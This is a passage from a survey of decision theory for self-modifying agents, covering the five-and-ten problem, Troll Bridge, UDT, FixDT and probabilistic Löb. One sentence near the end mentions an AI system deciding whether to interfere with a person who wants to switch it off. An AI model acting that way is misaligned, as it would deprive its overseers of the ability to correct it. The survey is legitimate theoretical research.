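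*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) traces the problem to comparing actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents avoid it because they need a proof only about the action they take. An agent that accepts any action it can prove is worth at least 7 will never take the five, because it would need a true proof that the five is worth at least 7. But an agent that keeps a fallback unless it can prove that another action is better has to compare the two, so it is vulnerable to the problem again. For example, a self-modifying agent whose fallback is to keep its current code could prove that keeping it would yield nothing, and then install worse code.

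### Why experience does not correct the mistake

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how a logical inductor could fail to discover that the ten is worth more, even though it learns from what happens. Suppose an agent takes whichever bill its inductor expects to pay more, and one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. The trader makes conditional bets, which are void if their condition is false. It bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the five, and nothing if it takes the ten. These bets set the prices, so the agent takes the five. The trader was right about the five and its bet about the ten is void, so it loses no money and can do the same in the next round.

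*passing troll bridge* found a gap in this argument. Once the theorem prover has published "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10", a bet on that sentence cannot lose in any plausible world, so the algorithm's budgets no longer limit it. A trader with very little money can then buy enough shares to overwhelm the rich one. The post still suggests that the order in which proofs arrive could lead an inductor to settle on either bill. In harder problems, no proof about the payoff arrives, so the agent has to generalise from experience, which contains no examples of the action it never takes.

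### Taking any action one proves one will not take

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that prevents an agent from proving what it will not do. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) applies the rule to an agent with an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves any given sentence.

1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves would follow from it.
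3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe." It solves the five-and-ten problem by ruling out false proofs about the payoffs. Suppose PA proved that taking the ten pays nothing. From the rules of the problem, PA also proves that taking the ten pays 10, so it would prove that the agent does not take the ten. By the first step, the agent would then take the ten, and PA would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen if PA is sound, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the ten.

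Benson-Tilsen considers agents that have a list of possible payoffs for each action and go down the list until they reach one that PA proves would follow from the action. If PA proves that the agent won't take the action, every payoff passes this test, so the agent accepts the first one listed. Benson-Tilsen shows that only lists that start with the highest possible payoff can guarantee the best choice in every problem. With such a list, a proof that the agent won't take an action makes that action look as good as possible, which has the same effect as the chicken rule.

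The rule works by deliberately limiting what the agent can know about itself. Benson-Tilsen also notes that it isn't clear whether an agent that can edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is harder to apply to probabilities. In the 2013 system of Christiano and colleagues, a rule that the agent must take any action with probability zero may only ensure that each action has an infinitesimal probability, smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

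### Trying actions at random

An agent can never be completely sure that its hardware will work correctly, so it could give every action some small probability. Conditional expected utility is then well defined for every action, but that doesn't make it a sensible way to judge them. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning if it did. If this is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

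An agent that explores takes each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. This gives it evidence about taking the ten-dollar bill, and an agent that uses a logical inductor learns to take the ten except when it explores. If the agent could tell when it was about to explore, it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

Some actions are too dangerous to try even once. If an agent that explores forever has a button that destroys the world, it will eventually press it. For a self-modifying agent, a bad rewrite of its own code might be just as irreversible, since the rewrite could remove the code that would have undone it.

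Exploration also gives misleading results when someone is predicting the agent. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes such a case. For example, suppose the agent gets the bill it takes, plus 100 times the probability a predictor assigned to it taking the five. The agent takes the bill it favours less on 1% of rounds, and the predictor knows this but not which rounds.

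| Usual choice | Bonus | Payoff from taking the five | Payoff from taking the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Five | 99 | 104 | 109 |

Whatever the agent usually chooses, it sees that taking the ten pays 5 more than taking the five. It therefore settles on the ten and usually gets 11, though it would usually have got 104 if it habitually took the five. Exploration measures the effect of an unexpected action, but a predictor responds to what the agent usually does. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read their source code. The applicant might get away with a rare, random theft, but the interviewer would not hire them if their policy was to steal.

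### Choosing a policy

An agent can judge an action it won't take by asking what would happen if a different program, one that takes that action, stood in its place. For example, a program that always takes the ten would get 10. This claim is not trivially true, because that program does take the ten. But this method ignores any copies of the agent elsewhere. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it replaces one player and leaves the other unchanged, so it recommends defecting.

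An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that would have been best to commit to before it observed anything. A policy assigns an action to each possible observation. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* adapts UDT to logical inductors by having the agent use the prices from an early day to choose a policy that it will follow later. On that day the inductor has not yet worked out what the agent will do, so its prices can still link a policy of taking the five with a large bonus from the predictor.

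Choosing the day is difficult. If it is too early, the prices are mostly noise, and if it is too late, they already reflect information the agent would prefer to leave out. The post offers no principled way to choose, and calls the method "a dirty trick". UDT also assumes that the earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent much smaller than its environment cannot do.

An agent that chooses each action separately has its own problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that learns a random bit, 0 or 1, which its predictor does not know. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say 100, if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five had the bit been 0. Once the agent knows the bit, it has no reason to take the five, so it always gets 10. If it committed to taking the five whenever the bit is 0, it would get 5 half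 the time and 110 the other half, an average of 57.5. Before it learns the bit, the agent would therefore want to rewrite its own decision rule.

### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge, a problem Abram Demski wrote up based on earlier results by Sam Eisenstat, shows how the chicken rule can fail. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. But if it crosses for a bad reason, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.

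In the version for proof-based agents, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent crosses exactly when PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves S, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10. PA therefore proves that crossing pays both 10 and −10, and so that the agent does not cross.
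3. The agent crosses because a certain proof exists. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. This shows that if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can carry out the whole argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves S.

If PA is consistent, it therefore cannot also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent stays, even though the troll would have left the bridge intact.

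Models of PA help explain this result. The agent crosses only in models where "PA is consistent" is false, and the troll destroys the bridge in all of them. So when the agent reasons about crossing, it considers only worlds in which PA seems to be inconsistent.

Suppose an agent uses probabilities to decide whether to cross the bridge, and is certain of anything PA proves. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, which is the chicken rule. It stays if it assigns probability zero to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if the two are equal. The troll now destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

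1. Suppose PA proves S, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of S. If it gave crossing any positive probability, the expected utility of crossing would be −10, and it would stay.
3. So it must have given crossing probability zero, and the chicken rule made it cross.
4. The troll destroys the bridge, so S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S, so the agent is certain that crossing would bring −10. It stays.

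The size of the loss does not matter. Suppose the agent would lose only a millionth of a unit if the bridge were destroyed. Even with a 99% chance of that loss, crossing would be worth about 0.1 on average. The agent still stays, because it is certain that the bridge would be destroyed if it crossed.

Replacing the chicken rule with random exploration does not help if the troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of exploration. *passing troll bridge* examines this version for logical inductors. It concludes that an inductor probably learns to stay if it becomes certain of every sentence as soon as a proof appears. The standard algorithm seems able to fail too, because traders can bet on a proved sentence without limit. If a proof appeared that crossing was disastrous, these bets would make the agent stay except when exploring. The proof's conclusion would then be true,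 which gives the link between proof and truth that Löb's theorem requires.

The post also describes a modified inductor that limits how many shares each trader can buy or sell, even after a proof appears. A rich trader can then keep the price of a successful crossing high enough for the agent to cross. The author calls the solution "horribly hacky", and the argument relies on an unproved claim that a poorer gambler facing bad odds is very unlikely ever to catch up with a richer one.

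### Is it a mistake to refuse?

Defenders of the refusal point out that the proof-based agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe. Such a proof would show that PA is inconsistent, so anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. On this view, the agent, which knows its own code, is right to expect an explosion if it crosses.

Eisenstat's original example and a reply to it appear in *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. The argument in the example infers from the action that the agent must have found a proof, and from this that PA is inconsistent. The reply is that this reasoning runs from effect to cause, because the proof search causes the action. The logic is valid, but the agent needs to know what crossing would cause, and crossing cannot make arithmetic inconsistent.

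Demski accepts that an agent that acts only on proof may reasonably refuse to cross, since it cannot prove its own logic consistent. But he thinks the probabilistic agent is wrong to refuse. He compares it to a chess player who sees a winning queen sacrifice but rejects it, reasoning that only bad players sacrifice their queens and that a bad player would go on to spoil the win. The comparison fits because the probabilistic agent can take a calculated risk, and it had no reason to think crossing was dangerous until it assumed it would refuse.

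In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski adds that an agent could reasonably refuse to cross if it assigned a high probability to PA being inconsistent. Troll Bridge is troubling because the agent refuses whatever probabilities it started with. By contrast, an agent that learns only by trial and error and starts out believing that crossing is good will cross, get 10 and keep crossing.

Respecting logic less strictly can block the argument, but Demski finds this unprincipled, because an agent that then improved its reasoning would make worse decisions. Another option is for the agent to estimate what crossing would cause without using conditional probabilities. Suppose this estimate is 10. Even if PA proved S, the agent would still cross for an ordinary reason, and the bridge would survive. The step from "PA proves S" to "S is true" then fails, so Löb's theorem no longer gives a proof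 of S.

But Demski also argues that an agent whose causal estimates differ from its conditional expectations will accept bets that are certain to lose. He therefore wants the two to agree in situations that actually arise and differ only in hypothetical arguments like the one about the troll. With no proof of S, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10, so the two would agree at the bridge. Demski had not yet constructed a decision theory that guarantees this.

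## Should an agent assign probabilities to its own choice, and which ones if several fit?

In the five-and-ten problem and at Troll Bridge, an agent goes wrong because it reaches a conclusion about its own action before it has chosen. It could avoid this by having no opinion about what it will do. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued, for other reasons, that an agent choosing among options should not assign probabilities to them.

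Expected utility seems to allow an agent to assign no probabilities to its own actions. It uses P(o | a), the probability of the outcome o given the action a, which we defined by dividing by P(a). But Frank Ramsey thought one could have a conditional probability without any definite probability for its condition. An agent built this way never has to divide by the probability of an action, although it still needs some basis for judging actions it has never taken.

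### The case against probabilities for one's options

Spohn proposed his "no probabilities for acts" principle in 1977. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he explains that an agent forms an intention from its desires and its beliefs about what each action would lead to. The agent may then believe that it will do what it intends, but that belief comes too late to affect the intention, so a model of the decision should leave it out.

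A second argument comes from betting. Suppose action a is worth 10 to an agent and action b is worth 4. A bookmaker offers a ticket that pays 1 if the agent takes a. At a price of 0.99, buying the ticket and taking a is worth 10.01, more than any other combination. This combination is best at any price below 1, so the agent will pay almost the full prize, however unsure it was about taking a.

Now suppose the ticket pays 10 if the agent takes b. At a price of 3, buying it and taking b is worth 11, so the agent buys it and switches to b. At a price of 5, that combination is worth only 9, so the agent declines the ticket and takes a. We can infer from its bets how much it prefers a to b, but not which action it expected to take.

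In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) draws a further conclusion from the first ticket, assuming that the agent's probabilities are the rates at which it will bet.

1. The agent prefers a, so it will pay up to the full prize for a ticket on a. Its probability for a is therefore 1.
2. It is then certain that it will not take b.
3. An action that the agent is certain it will not take is not one of its options.
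4. Its only option is a, so there is nothing left to decide.

Levi does not call this contradictory, since an agent could regard itself as having no choice. But a theory of rational choice should sometimes rule out an available option, and here it never could. Levi concludes that an agent should not assign probabilities to its options while it is deliberating. The agent could still assign them numbers that it does not use to calculate expected utility, but he considers such numbers useless.

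Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, arrives at a similar rule by way of the liar paradox. Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in total. A completely trustworthy Mr Z. promises him another $100 if he chooses irrationally. If Adam takes one box to get the bonus, his choice is rational, so he doesn't get it. Taking two boxes to get the bonus fails for the same reason. Gaifman concludes that Adam cannot use the promise as a reason, so he should ignore it and take both boxes. A general ban on such circular reasoning implies the restrictions that Levi and Spohn place on self-prediction.

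### Replies from Rabinowicz, Hájek and Joyce

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) disputes the link between probabilities and betting rates. If offering a bet changes how likely an event is, the price someone will pay for the bet does not measure their earlier probability for the event. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) gives an example in which you are confident that you will fall asleep tonight, but might lie awake worrying if you stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep. This reply defeats the betting argument. Campbell-Moore similarly concluded that an agent should not bet at its own odds on a sentence that depends on those odds.

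Hájek rejects other steps in Levi's argument. You can be certain that you will choose red wine and still be able to choose white, so certainty does not remove an option. And an agent that is certain it will choose rationally may still be working out which choice is rational. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent sees the answer immediately, but such an agent would never deliberate. A program that is still calculating does have to deliberate. Until it finishes, a logical inductor can give it probabilities for its possible conclusions.

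Refusing to assign these probabilities also rules out assigning some others. Suppose you have a twin who always chooses as you do. Assigning a probability to your twin's choice would also assign one to yours, so you can't have either. Hájek also points to theories that need probabilities for one's own actions. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent starts with a probability for each option and raises it for options that look better than its current mix of options. It then recalculates and repeats until the probabilities settle.

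James Joyce accepts part of Spohn's view. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes him calling it a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." But he thinks beliefs about one's own decisions help to cause one's actions. Following David Velleman, he argues that such beliefs are self-fulfilling, because becoming sure that you will decide on an act makes it true that you will. As the act's advantages become clearer, your confidence that you will choose it rises, and when that confidence reaches 1, you have decided. Since the belief provides its own evidence, you can ignore other evidence about what you are likely to do, such as your past behavior. Joyce calls this evidential autonomy.

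Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce counts an intention as involving a belief, while Ramsey and Levi count the belief as a result of the intention. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) resists equating the intention with the belief. If neuroscientists who control your thoughts through a chip tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them, you can predict the walk from this evidence. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but that view is based on your reasons for acting.

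In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price defend a version of Levi's view. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not your own mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are about to do, you normally consider what *to* do. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast today, and then whether you expect to order it. While you are deciding, the second question repeats the first. If she asks about tomorrow, you can answer with a prediction.

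On their account, a phone in your pocket could still calculate a probability that you will order toast, because the phone shares no responsibility for the decision and so is not part of the agent. The line between agent and predictor is harder to draw in the button program, where the predictor's output determines the action. Refusing to call that output the agent's own probability would not make it accurate. The Levi–Spohn view is therefore more useful as advice about designing a choice routine than as a claim about which numbers a program can contain.

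Even as advice, the rule that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its own choice while deliberating has exceptions. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) argues that an agent's choice can properly depend on its beliefs about how others predict it and on its own earlier beliefs about what it will do. If a payoff depends on a prediction, an agent that ignores the prediction may lose money.

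### Predicting later choices

An agent considering a rewrite has to predict what the new code will choose. It could not evaluate the rewrite if the ban on assigning probabilities to its own choices covered later ones, but Levi, Joyce and Ramsey do not extend the ban to all later choices. Levi allows an agent to assign probabilities to its actions when it is not deliberating about them. Joyce applies evidential autonomy only to the current decision. Ramsey thought you could ask of a future action "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by regarding your future self as if it were someone else.

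Hájek objects that if you have no probabilities for your own choices while deliberating, those probabilities would disappear and reappear. At noon you might give yourself an even chance of choosing red wine this evening. At seven you start deliberating and have no probability for it, and a few minutes later you are certain. Conditioning on evidence never removes a probability. You also can't set your probability at noon equal to the one you expect to have at seven, because you won't have one then.

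Liu and Price reply that anyone who needs time to think has such gaps. Suppose a detective was 75% confident that the butler did it, and is now thinking over new evidence. Saying she is still 75% confident would be misleading. This is a good answer for people, but the gaps matter more for a self-modifying agent. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors compares a sentence's probability on two days, so an agent can't apply the theorem to its own action unless it assigns that action a probability on both days.

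Spohn later modified the original principle so that only the actions the current decision settles have no probabilities in the agent's decision model. An agent can predict its later actions as it would anyone else's, by predicting its later beliefs and desires and applying decision theory to them. If a rewrite fixes a whole course of action, those actions are part of the present choice, but if it installs code that will decide later, the agent can assign probabilities to what that code will do.

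Spohn also treats a decision as an event with effects of its own. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money even if you don't drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't sincerely intend to.

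Spohn argues that your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your later drinking, so you should decide before midnight to drink the toxin, and then drink it. This requires you to refuse to reconsider the decision. A program that can rewrite itself overnight could drop the plan once it had been paid, and a scanner that read its code might detect that ability. To get the money, the program might first have to remove its ability to revise the decision.

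### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

As the handstand example showed, an agent cannot use accuracy to choose between two self-fulfilling beliefs. Abram Demski's *FixDT* (2023) proposes choosing the belief that leads to the better result. Scott Garrabrant came up with the name, which stands for fixed-point decision theory, and Demski credits him, Sam Eisenstat and others with many of the ideas.

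The agent starts with a view of what its response function f is, and then follows two rules:

- **Epistemic constraint:** adopt only probabilities that f returns unchanged.
- **Instrumental constraint:** among these fixed points, choose one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose an agent is about to install a new routine in two stages, both of which must succeed. It decides how much testing to do based on p, its probability that the installation will work. Each stage then succeeds independently with probability p, so the installation works with probability f(p) = p². The fixed points are 0 and 1.

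If a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one −2, the expected utility is −2 at the first fixed point and 10 at the second. The agent therefore becomes certain that the installation will work and tests it fully, and the installation works. It could not settle on a probability of 0.9, because the installation would then work with probability 0.81.

The same method can replace ordinary choice. Suppose a robot's motor runs with the probability that the robot assigns to its running. Then f(p) = p, so every probability is a fixed point. The robot adopts whichever probability has the best consequences, and the motor runs with that probability. In FixDT, choosing this probability is the decision, whereas Levi and Spohn wanted to remove the probability of an action from the decision.

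*On decision-prediction fixed points* similarly suggests that people who believe they can improve may work at it and succeed, while people who doubt it may not try. The post also notes a connection with Löb's theorem, by which an agent that relies on proof must accept S if it can prove "if S is provable, then S", whether or not S is good for it. A FixDT agent can choose a different fixed point if there is one.

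### Responses that jump

FixDT requires f to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point. Demski justifies the continuity requirement as a limit on how precisely an agent knows itself. Alex Mennen extended Garrabrant's idea to discontinuous responses by filling in the jumps. The construction first adds every limit point to the graph of f. Then, wherever the graph has several values for the same p, it adds every value between them. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the enlarged response has a fixed point.

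Suppose a colleague will help an agent finish a project if and only if the agent's probability of finishing is at least 0.4 and below 0.6. If the probability is lower, the colleague thinks the project is hopeless, and if it is higher, the colleague thinks the agent doesn't need help. The agent finishes if and only if it gets help. The only fixed point of f is 0, because the agent is certain to finish if its probability is in that range and certain not to finish otherwise.

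Filling in the jumps at 0.4 and 0.6 adds those two values as fixed points. If finishing is worth 10, the three fixed points are worth 0, 4 and 6, so the agent should choose 0.6. An exact probability of 0.6 would not get it any help, so Mennen adds a small random error that the agent cannot see. With errors of up to 0.01 in either direction, a probability centred on about 0.598 falls below 0.6 about 59.8% of the time, so the agent finishes with almost exactly the probability it expects.

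Mennen argues that if an agent chose to believe 0.5 because this would guarantee help, it would really expect to finish with probability 1. If the colleague responds to what the agent really expects, no help will come. But if the colleague only reads a number in the agent's memory, storing 0.5 there would work. That number would be a signal to the colleague, and the agent would have to keep its actual probability somewhere else.

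### Can experience reveal the better fixed point?

So far the agent has known f. In practice it has to learn how the world responds to its beliefs, and it sees only what happens under the beliefs it adopts. Demski considers an agent that takes a weighted average of several hypotheses about f. A hypothesis gains weight if it was pulling the agent's probability towards what then happened.

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the two-stage installation. One is the true response, p². The other, modelled on an example in *FixDT*, moves every probability halfway to 0, giving p/2. If the true hypothesis has weight w, the combined response is

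wp² + (1 − w)p/2.

For every w below 1, the only fixed point is 0. Even with 99% of the weight on the truth, a probability of 1 produces a response of 0.995, so the agent can't settle on 1. It has to believe that the installation will fail, and the installation does fail. Both hypotheses predicted this, so neither gains weight. Similarly, the rich trader's false bet about the ten in the five-and-ten problem was never tested.

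Exploring helps only partly. If the agent sometimes sets p to 0.8, the true hypothesis predicts success 64% of the time and its rival 40%, so repeated trials would shift weight towards the true hypothesis. But w would never reach 1, so 0 would remain the only exact fixed point. To choose p = 1, the agent would also have to accept approximate fixed points. With a tolerance of 0.01, it could do so once w reached 0.98.

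These trials also break the epistemic constraint, because the agent sets p to 0.8 without expecting success 80% of the time. They work only if the amount of testing depends on the value it sets for p and not on what it expects.

The agent can learn more easily if only one of the two stages has to succeed. Then f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², which still has fixed points at 0 and 1. Repeatedly applying f to 0.1 gives 0.19, 0.34, 0.57, 0.81 and 0.97, so 1 attracts nearby probabilities. In the original version, starting at 0.9 gives 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43, so 1 repels them.

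If the true hypothesis and its rival, p/2, start with equal weight, the better fixed point of their mixture is 0.5. The agent adopts it, and the installation works with probability 0.75, while the rival predicted 0.25. The true hypothesis therefore tends to gain weight, and when its weight reaches 90%, the better fixed point is about 0.94. But if the true hypothesis starts with a third of the weight or less, the only fixed point is 0 and the agent is stuck there.

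Demski gives an informal argument that agents can learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones, although a repelling one may be the best. One remedy is to design motors that shift the agent's probabilities towards better outcomes before acting on them. This makes good actions easier to learn, but the motor then has to work out which outcomes are better. At the extreme, the motor makes the whole decision, and the problem becomes one of ordinary decision theory again.

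### When inaccurate beliefs pay

FixDT does not let an agent believe whatever it would like to be true. If the chance of sunshine is 0.7 regardless of what the agent believes, the only fixed point is 0.7. An agent might suspect instead that the chance equals whatever probability it assigns, so that f(p) = p. But if it gives any weight to the hypothesis that the chance is always 0.7, and the rest to f(p) = p, the only fixed point is still 0.7. The same feature of mixtures eliminated the successful installation. An agent certain that f(p) = p would not be constrained in this way, because every probability would be a fixed point.

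Some false beliefs have good effects. *FixDT* describes a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast, so it keeps raising its forecasts to make them accurate. Its executives then decide to cut every forecast by 10%. This might prevent some runs, but the numbers are no longer probabilities, and viewers who notice will add the 10% back.

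A false belief can also make an agent's other beliefs more accurate. In a case from Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If q is her credence that the first child is there, each of the ten comes out to play with probability 1 − q/2.

If Emily believes what she sees, each of the ten other children has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is 1/2, so her expected squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. Her squared error is then 1, all of it from the first child. To minimise total error, she would therefore have to deny what she can plainly see. FixDT rules this out because the first child is there whatever Emily believes, so q = 0 is not part of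 any fixed point.

The same problem affects rewards for forecasters. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect the best score when they report their true probability, assuming the report does not affect the outcome. Squared error is proper. But if the report does affect the outcome, the best-scoring report is generally not a fixed point, as Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

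Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is p = 0.4. The forecaster's expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is 0.24 at the fixed point but only 0.2 at p = 0. The forecaster therefore scores best by announcing that the bank is certain to survive, despite knowing that it will then fail with probability 0.2. This false forecast scores better than the accurate one because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

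Oesterheld and co-authors also showed that if there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best report as close as we like to a fixed point. With more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this.

Alternatively, the forecaster could take the current chance of failure as given and ask only whether a different report would score better against that chance. After announcing 0, it finds that the chance is 0.2 and moves there, then to 0.3 and 0.35, approaching 0.4. It has reason to change every report except a fixed point. But this process need not lead to the best fixed point. In the two-stage installation, a forecaster that started at 0.9 and kept correcting itself would end up at 0.

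## Does an agent that maximises expected utility have a reason to rewrite itself?

An agent that acts only on proof meets the Löbian obstacle when it considers a successor with its own axioms. An agent that maximises expected utility needs only to expect that its later choices will do at least as well as anything it could force on itself now, not to prove that they will succeed. In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong argued that Löb's theorem fails for suitable systems of probability, so the theorem need not rule out this expectation. That does not show that an agent would have it.

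### Löb's proof with room for error

Armstrong considered a system that proves statements about its own probabilities, and he replaced provability in Löb's theorem with high probability. The probabilistic version would then be that, for any threshold t above 0, a system that proves "if Pr(Q) ≥ t, then Q" also proves Q.

The proof needs counterparts of the three derivability conditions, and the system must be able to prove the second and third about itself.

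- If the system proves A, it also proves that Pr(A) is at least 0.99, or any other number below 1.
- If A → B falls short of certainty by x, and A falls short by y, then B falls short by at most x + y.
- If Pr(A) is at least some number, the system is as close to certain as we like that Pr(A) is at least any *smaller* number.

Suppose the system proves "if Pr(Q) ≥ 0.9, then Q". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q". The system can now reason as follows.

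1. Suppose Pr(L) ≥ 0.951.
2. L implies "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q", and this implication has a probability of at least 0.99. So "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q" has a probability of at least 0.941.
3. By the third condition, "Pr(L) ≥ 0.95" has a probability of at least 0.99.
4. From lines 2 and 3, Pr(Q) is at least 0.931. That is above 0.9, so Q.

The system has proved that if Pr(L) ≥ 0.951, then Q. To conclude L, it must prove that Q also follows from Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, but it has no argument for values of Pr(L) from 0.95 up to 0.951. Replacing 0.951 with 0.9501 narrows this gap but can't close it, because the third condition always involves some loss. Without that loss, the system could prove L, then that Pr(L) is high, and then Q.

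Armstrong also gave a counterexample to show that the theorem itself is false, not just that its proof fails. Let F be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The system proves not-F, so it proves that Pr(not-F) is above 0.9. If it also knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves that Pr(F) is below 0.1. It can therefore prove "if Pr(F) ≥ 0.1, then F", because it can prove that the premise is false. The probabilistic Löb's theorem would then let it prove 0 = 1, which a consistent system cannot do.

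This argument does not work in Peano arithmetic, which refutes 0 = 1 but cannot prove that it does not also prove 0 = 1. By contrast, a system that can establish that its probabilities add up can rule out giving high probability to both a sentence and its negation. The counterexample does not use the third condition. RKf, the theory of self-referential probability that Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb proposed, is consistent and meets the remaining conditions.

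This removes an obstacle without giving the agent a reason to trust itself. The system could prove "if Pr(F) ≥ 0.1, then F" only because it knew that it gave F a lower probability. For an open question, an agent that is sometimes 90% sure of a falsehood should not prove such a statement. It needs to compare leaving its code alone with changing it. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling, Abram Demski writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach, partly because he thinks expected utility is a better way to look at agents than proving a safety condition for every action.

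### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into moments, each of which makes one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the later one. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications. A design tiles if earlier moments trust later ones when the list includes changes that would break the design. The definition of trust also applies between two separate agents, as when a person decides whether to leave an AI system as it is, or an AI system decides whether to interfere with a person who wants to switch it off.

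An argument that a property tiles usually relies on other properties, which have to persist too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) raises the same issue for systems that revise their own method of improvement, where someone has to recheck the guarantees that held for the old method once the new one selects successors.

In the formal model, a policy assigns an action to every observation, and the agent's memory counts as part of the observation. A self-modifying action forces particular responses to particular observations, whatever the agent's code would otherwise have chosen. For example, suppose a delivery robot decides in the morning how much to charge its battery and in the afternoon which route to take. A full charge makes it late, which pays off only on the long route. The expected utilities are:

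| | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| Full charge | 10 | 4 |
| Partial charge | 2 | 5 |

In the morning, the robot can also take a self-modifying action, which is to charge fully and rewire itself to take the long route. Each self-modifying action has a harmless double that looks identical from outside. In this case, the robot charges fully and imitates the rewiring without changing its circuits.

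A policy's *effective policy* behaves the same way without any self-modification. We can find it by replacing a self-modifying action with its double, changing the policy to include the responses that action would have forced, and repeating until no self-modifying actions remain. If the robot's policy is "charge fully and rewire, then take the short route", the rewiring makes it take the long route instead, so the effective policy is "charge fully and pretend to rewire, then take the long route".

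This replacement must always end and give the same result, so the model excludes endless loops of modifications and pairs of modifications that compete to set the same response. Modifications always work, and they cannot inspect the current policy to decide how to change it.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

An agent that updates on what it sees can have a reason to rewrite itself. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 in expectation, and refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that has seen heads can only lose $10 by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, the agent would therefore want to rewrite the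 code that will make it refuse.

UDT pays without any rewriting. As *updateless decision theory* explains, the usual evidential rule maximises expected utility given both the action and the observations, and Wei Dai's first version of UDT simply drops the observations. This version, UDT 1.0, responds to an observation o with the action a that has the highest

E(u | my response to o is a),

where u is utility and the expectation uses the agent's original probabilities, its prior. UDT 1.1 instead chooses the whole policy π with the highest

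E(u | my policy is π).

Dai made the change because an agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

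UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers each round separately. If it assigns probability q to pressing green in the other round, regardless of what it presses in this one, then green is worth $10q and red is worth $5(1 − q), so red is better whenever q is below 1/3. An agent that expects to press red therefore presses red both times and gets $5. Its expectation is self-fulfilling, like the yoga student's certainty of failing the handstand.

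The second round is a different observation because the agent knows which round it is in. If the rounds looked identical, the agent would give the same response in both, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

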